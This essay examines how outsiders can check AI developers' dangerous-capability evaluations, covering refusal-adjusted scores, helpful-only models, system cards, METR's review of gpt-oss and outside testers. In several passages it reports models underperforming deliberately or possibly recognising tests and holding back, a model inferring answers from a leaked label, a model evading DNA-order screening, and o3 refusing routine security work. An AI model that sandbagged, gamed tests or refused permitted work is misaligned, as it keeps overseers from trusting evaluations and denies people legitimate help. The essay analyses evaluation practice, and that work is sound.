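Some outside tests of modified models measure whether the models comply with harmful requests, not how capable they are. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a pilot test of whether AI models would help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two were versions that third parties had modified to remove refusals and put online. These complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all the models, 57% of answers were full refusals.

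The 100% figure measures willingness to answer. A tiny model that knew nothing about weapons could get the same score by attempting to answer every request. Compliance can also change while a model's knowledge stays the same. In the pilot, the compliance rate rose from 17% to 42% when the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed its stated purpose from causing harm to research.

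Tech Against Terrorism also compared some answers with what a competent person could find through web searches. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This is more direct evidence about capability, but one such answer was enough for a model to be counted, and the fifteen include models with their refusals intact. The result therefore does not show that removing refusals made any model more capable.

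A larger test in October covered more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, one of Meta's small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 for safety, and a version without refusals scored about 3. This drop does not show that the modified version had become far more capable. When Dombrowski and colleagues weakened the refusals of a Llama model of the same size, its score for biology knowledge rose by at most one point. Tech Against Terrorism states that its benchmark measures whether a model hands over what a user asks for, not whether a person could act on it.

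These results therefore cannot show that a developer underestimated what its model could do, but they can count against a developer that relied on refusals to keep an open-weight model safe.

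## What public reports let outsiders check

To compare their own score with a developer's, outsiders need to know which version of the model the developer tested, how the developer counted refusals and whether it trained the model for the task. Usually their only source is the system card. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic include much of this information, especially about refusals.

### Recent system cards

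The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with several of Anthropic's cards for its Claude Opus models.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free variant | Scores on three of the four current tests for Critical biology | Several helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6; influence-campaign tests of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |
| Refusals | Two scores for each High biology test, one of which counts refusals as correct | 1,000 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6, searched for refusals and poor effort |
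| With and without safeguards | SecureBio tested both kinds of version | Hacking results for Opus 4.8 in both conditions |

The card for Opus 4.6 shows how much detail a developer can give about the versions it tested. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some had been through broad safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the version Anthropic planned to release. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. This check is sensible because helpful-only versions of Claude have sometimes refused or underperformed, but an older model may miss subtle underperformance by a newer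 one.

Readers can miss an improvement in a model's dangerous capabilities if a developer reports only results with safeguards on. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests without safeguards, but that the two did about equally well with safeguards on.

A refusal-free, or "helpful-only", version was even more useful in Anthropic's tests of whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the ordinary Opus 5 refused, while the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

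Task-specific fine-tuning is harder to find in public reports. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI reports scores for the ordinary model and a helpful-only one, but mentions no version trained for the task. In one test, Astra receives 5,000 labelled variants of a virus used to deliver genes and must predict how well another 1,100 will work. Astra can write and run programs, so it could build a small prediction model from the examples, but this is still a test of Astra with tools (level four). OpenAI may have fine-tuned Astra for biology without reporting a score. It did publish scores for a fine-tuned gpt-oss, in line with its policy of matching tests to the access that attackers will have.

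### What OpenAI's adjusted scores mean

OpenAI gives two scores for each of the four tests it uses to assess High biological capability, along with a warning level based on the performance of human experts:

| Biology test | Correct answers | Refusals counted as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
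| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI explains the adjustment in its description of the tacit knowledge test. It counts every refusal as correct, along with every "safe completion", an answer that deliberately leaves out part of what the user asked for. If OpenAI did the same on the other tests, the two scores are the lower and upper bounds on what Astra would have scored if it had tried to answer every question in full.

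On three of the tests, Astra's refusals don't affect whether it scores above the warning level. It is above that level in virology and on TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal counts as a failure, and below it on ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts as a success.

The tacit knowledge result is less clear. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%. That is plausible, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may be harder. Random guessing would add about four correct answers, for a score of 70%. OpenAI writes that Astra is above the threshold "once we account for refusals", but this follows only if Astra could have answered most of the 16 correctly. Giving those questions to a helpful-only version would be a better test.

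Still, the adjustment errs in the safer direction for a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous. It works less well for tracking progress, because a new model can get a higher adjusted score by refusing questions that the old one got wrong.

Readers also have to notice that the same card uses two methods of adjusting for refusals. SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, left refused questions out of its "refusal-corrected" scores. By that method, Astra would score 86% on the tacit knowledge test, compared with 63% before adjustment and 90% with OpenAI's adjustment. SecureBio reported a corrected score of 57.8% on its own virology test. Applying the same method to OpenAI's figures for what appear to be the same questions gives about 60%, so the two organizations probably ran the test in similar ways.

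For three tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI gives the scores of both the ordinary and the helpful-only Astra:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

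The similar scores suggest that making the helpful-only version did not badly damage the model's abilities, at least on tasks like these. They also suggest that refusals did not keep Astra below the warning levels. OpenAI calls those levels preliminary and expects to change them. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Scores alone may not reveal that a test is faulty. OpenAI has retired a test in which a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The instructions did not say that only one would, but some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, which outsiders do not normally see. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on this test, while the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra both scored 0%. Because the helpful-only version also scored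 0%, refusals are unlikely to explain Astra's result.

Cards can also change after release. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September and corrected some of the health scores on 22 September because it had configured the tests wrongly. It also warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. An outsider comparing Astra with an older model should therefore take both scores from the same card and note its date. OpenAI publishes a log of its changes, and Stelling and colleagues criticize safety frameworks for lacking such logs.

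### Results without reasons

A developer can report its scores accurately without explaining why they show that a model is safe. This was Stein-Perlman's main criticism of company reports in 2025. He argued that the results often looked strong and that companies usually didn't say which results would have changed their minds.

His examples came from all the leading companies. OpenAI's o3 mostly matched or beat human experts on its biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was below High. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would have considered it safe even if it were stronger.

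Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had released with stricter safeguards. Stein-Perlman observed that a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous. He also thought Anthropic's thresholds on two biology tests were absurd.

The hacking results had similar problems. OpenAI said its models solved too few professional hacking challenges to be dangerous, but Deep Research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be dangerous. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman was more willing to accept DeepMind's conclusion about hacking because the scores were low, although DeepMind had not said what score would worry it either.

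He asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their conclusions, which they could easily do. Better elicitation and some means of holding companies to account would be harder. One sceptical reader replied that companies have little reason to publish anything that makes them look bad, but noted that outsiders can check some claims against the public models. This works best for claims about refusals, because outsiders testing a closed model's abilities have to get past the refusals and filters that the developer could remove.

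OpenAI has since met part of the first request. It gives a warning level for each of Astra's main biology tests and explains where most of the levels came from. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI also separates the tests it uses to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results are supposed to matter most.

Outsiders still have to guess how OpenAI combines the test results. Astra passed the warning level on at least two of the four High biology tests, and on a third if it could have correctly answered most of the questions it refused. OpenAI does not say how many tests a model must pass to count as High. It has described the decision as holistic and based on many kinds of evidence.

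Anthropic's reports on its newest models raise the same difficulty. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company released them on 9 November as one underlying model with different safeguards. For its biology assessment, Anthropic had experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

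Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asks what higher score would have changed it. The low feasibility scores are good reason to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist. Without a stated limit, though, Anthropic could accept a somewhat higher score with each release, and outsiders could not say when it should have stopped.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

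METR saw much more of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss than ordinary readers could. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini used in preliminary experiments. METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers and made their recommendations.

METR's review, published in October 2025, examined only whether OpenAI's method could show that an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It did not assess the model's abilities overall or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI narrowed the review further by setting a limit of 14 business days for any improvement.

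METR classed six of its 17 recommendations as highly urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A higher score on this test might have decided whether OpenAI rated a model High. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and retested all the models. It also added training data that was more like the test, which it made by having o3 insert errors into biology protocols.

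METR also urgently asked OpenAI to describe the attacker it had in mind and to show how scores changed when the model had more computing power during a test. OpenAI described the attacker's money, skill and data. METR wanted the score comparison for both biology and hacking, and OpenAI provided it for one test.

METR also asked OpenAI to publish refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to say which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI responded with several graphs that included a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, and METR counted the request as fulfilled. The graphs let readers see how much of the gain came from ending refusals and how much came later. Sorting each failure by cause would also show, for example, whether the questions a model refused were the hardest ones.

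OpenAI did not fully meet the request for clear criteria on when to call a model High. It told METR that it considered test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence together. Including safeguards is odd, since a capability threshold is meant to determine which safeguards a model needs.

When OpenAI later mentioned its internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, it withheld the thresholds, its reasons for them, and how it had recorded them. Astra's card improves on this because readers can at least compare its scores with stated warning levels.

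The two organisations count the adopted recommendations differently. METR says OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the number as nine. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 5 | 7 |
| Additional tests | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 1 | 3 |

METR rated the request for clear criteria as only partially addressed and did not count it among the eight. Counting it would give nine, which is the most likely reason for the difference, but METR does not give one. Either way, OpenAI adopted most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the advice on additional tests.

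METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it kept all its conclusions but made one significant edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft from a passage about the criteria for High, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell how the study changed on the point METR was least satisfied with. METR's disclosure of the edit is valuable because readers would not otherwise know that anything had been removed.

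### What outside testers receive

SecureBio gets some of the best access of any outside tester. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the planned release version with OpenAI's biological filters off, and of a "railfree" version that also lacked trained refusals. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the models, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

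The railfree version was essential for a test of whether a model could evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. The planned release version refused the task outright, even with the filters off. The railfree version set a record, using a known approach that would be inconvenient in practice.

After OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to Sol, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards. Sol answered 99% of harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Outsiders can run this kind of test without a special version of the model, because the test measures the product's own refusals.

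SecureBio's results also show why readers should be careful when comparing reports. One benchmark measures how much of the published performance of biological AI tools a model recovers when it has to rebuild them from scientific papers. On Astra's card, the helpful-only Astra scores 83% and Sol scores 69% on the same six tasks, a gain of 14 points. SecureBio's June report gives Sol 82%, but presumably on a different set of tasks, so comparing Astra's score with that one is less fair and would show a gain of only one point.

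Government testers have received similar access for some work. UK AISI had helpful-only models for its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, and the filters were off when UK AISI and CAISI compared American closed models with Kimi K3. According to OpenAI's table of contents, Astra's card has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. These tests concern how Astra behaves, so they can't replace a test of what it could do in biology or hacking.

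Anthropic and OpenAI had less access when they tested each other's public models in June and July 2025. Each ran its own safety tests through the other's developer API, and each company relaxed some of its external filters. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. The models could still refuse requests, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes refused routine security work such as reviewing a document. Anthropic also could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning.

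This access was adequate for most of the exchange, because Anthropic mainly wanted to know how the models were inclined to behave. It would have been a poor basis for measuring dangerous abilities. Bowman and colleagues did use a helpful-only model, Claude Opus 4, but as the tester in conversations with OpenAI's models.

METR regularly tests Anthropic's own models as an outside evaluator. It assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another firm, Frontier Design, as testers of that model before release. For Mythos 5.2, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A low score from such a version would be reassuring because the released model is weaker.

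Readers can also use METR's independent figures to challenge the developer. Mowshowitz cites a METR report that estimates the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for speeding up AI research. The estimate is for a newer internal model, so it does not prove Anthropic wrong, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

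### When testers disagree

Outside results are most useful when they differ from the developer's. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for High biology capability and made only small gains on the tests for Critical. But Mowshowitz reports that an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

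He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. This is worth investigating because OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests undetected when told to. But that does not show that a model would do so without being told, and Sequitur may have measured skills that OpenAI's tests leave out. Publishing both sets of scores does not show which explanation is right. Fine-tuning the model on the tests where it did badly would help, because a large gain from a few examples would suggest that it already had the ability.

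OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, also got different results when they tested Astra's hacking ability. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's experts, however, describe Astra breaking into a widely used browser and an operating system without human guidance. Its first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

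The difference may come from elicitation. OpenAI let Astra search the web and run up to 64 helper agents at once, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two also chose different targets. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not named the browser or operating system.

### What developers should keep secret

OpenAI had a good reason not to name them. Astra had found previously unknown flaws that the companies responsible might not have fixed yet. Similarly, OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers.

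Secrecy does less harm here because OpenAI was reporting that Astra was dangerous. The Critical rating required OpenAI to add costly safeguards, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. A developer that rates a model below a threshold benefits from that rating, so it should have to show more of its evidence.

Keeping test questions private also helps prevent models from learning the answers in training, which can inflate their scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had learned about such flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

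When a developer keeps its test questions private, outsiders cannot run the unmodified model on them to check the developer's score. OpenAI has not published its tacit knowledge questions, and three of its current Critical biology tests use unpublished laboratory results. If a university group fine-tunes a model and it scores well on some other biology test, OpenAI can reply that the tests are different. A developer could reduce this problem by letting a trusted outside organisation hold the questions and run them on other people's modified models.

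Most of what outsiders need is much less sensitive than the test questions. A developer can publish its refusal counts, whether it fine-tuned the model for the task, the model version and tools it used, and its warning levels without helping anyone make a weapon.

Publishing the details of fine-tuning requires more care. If a developer reported that 200 textbook problems and $5,000 had doubled an open-weight model's score, attackers would learn that the method was cheap and effective. With a closed model that customers cannot train, only someone who had stolen the weights could use that information. A responsible developer would also withhold the weights of a model that fine-tuning had made dangerous, so attackers would mostly learn from the results published with an open-weight release that this training had not made the model dangerous. The developer could publish the approximate cost and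 the final score, and show the training data only to reviewers.

Confidential review works best if the developer can remove hazardous details but cannot control the reviewers' conclusions. METR's agreement gave OpenAI more power than that, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Reviewers could then confirm that a developer had not moved a threshold after seeing the score, even if the test questions stayed secret.
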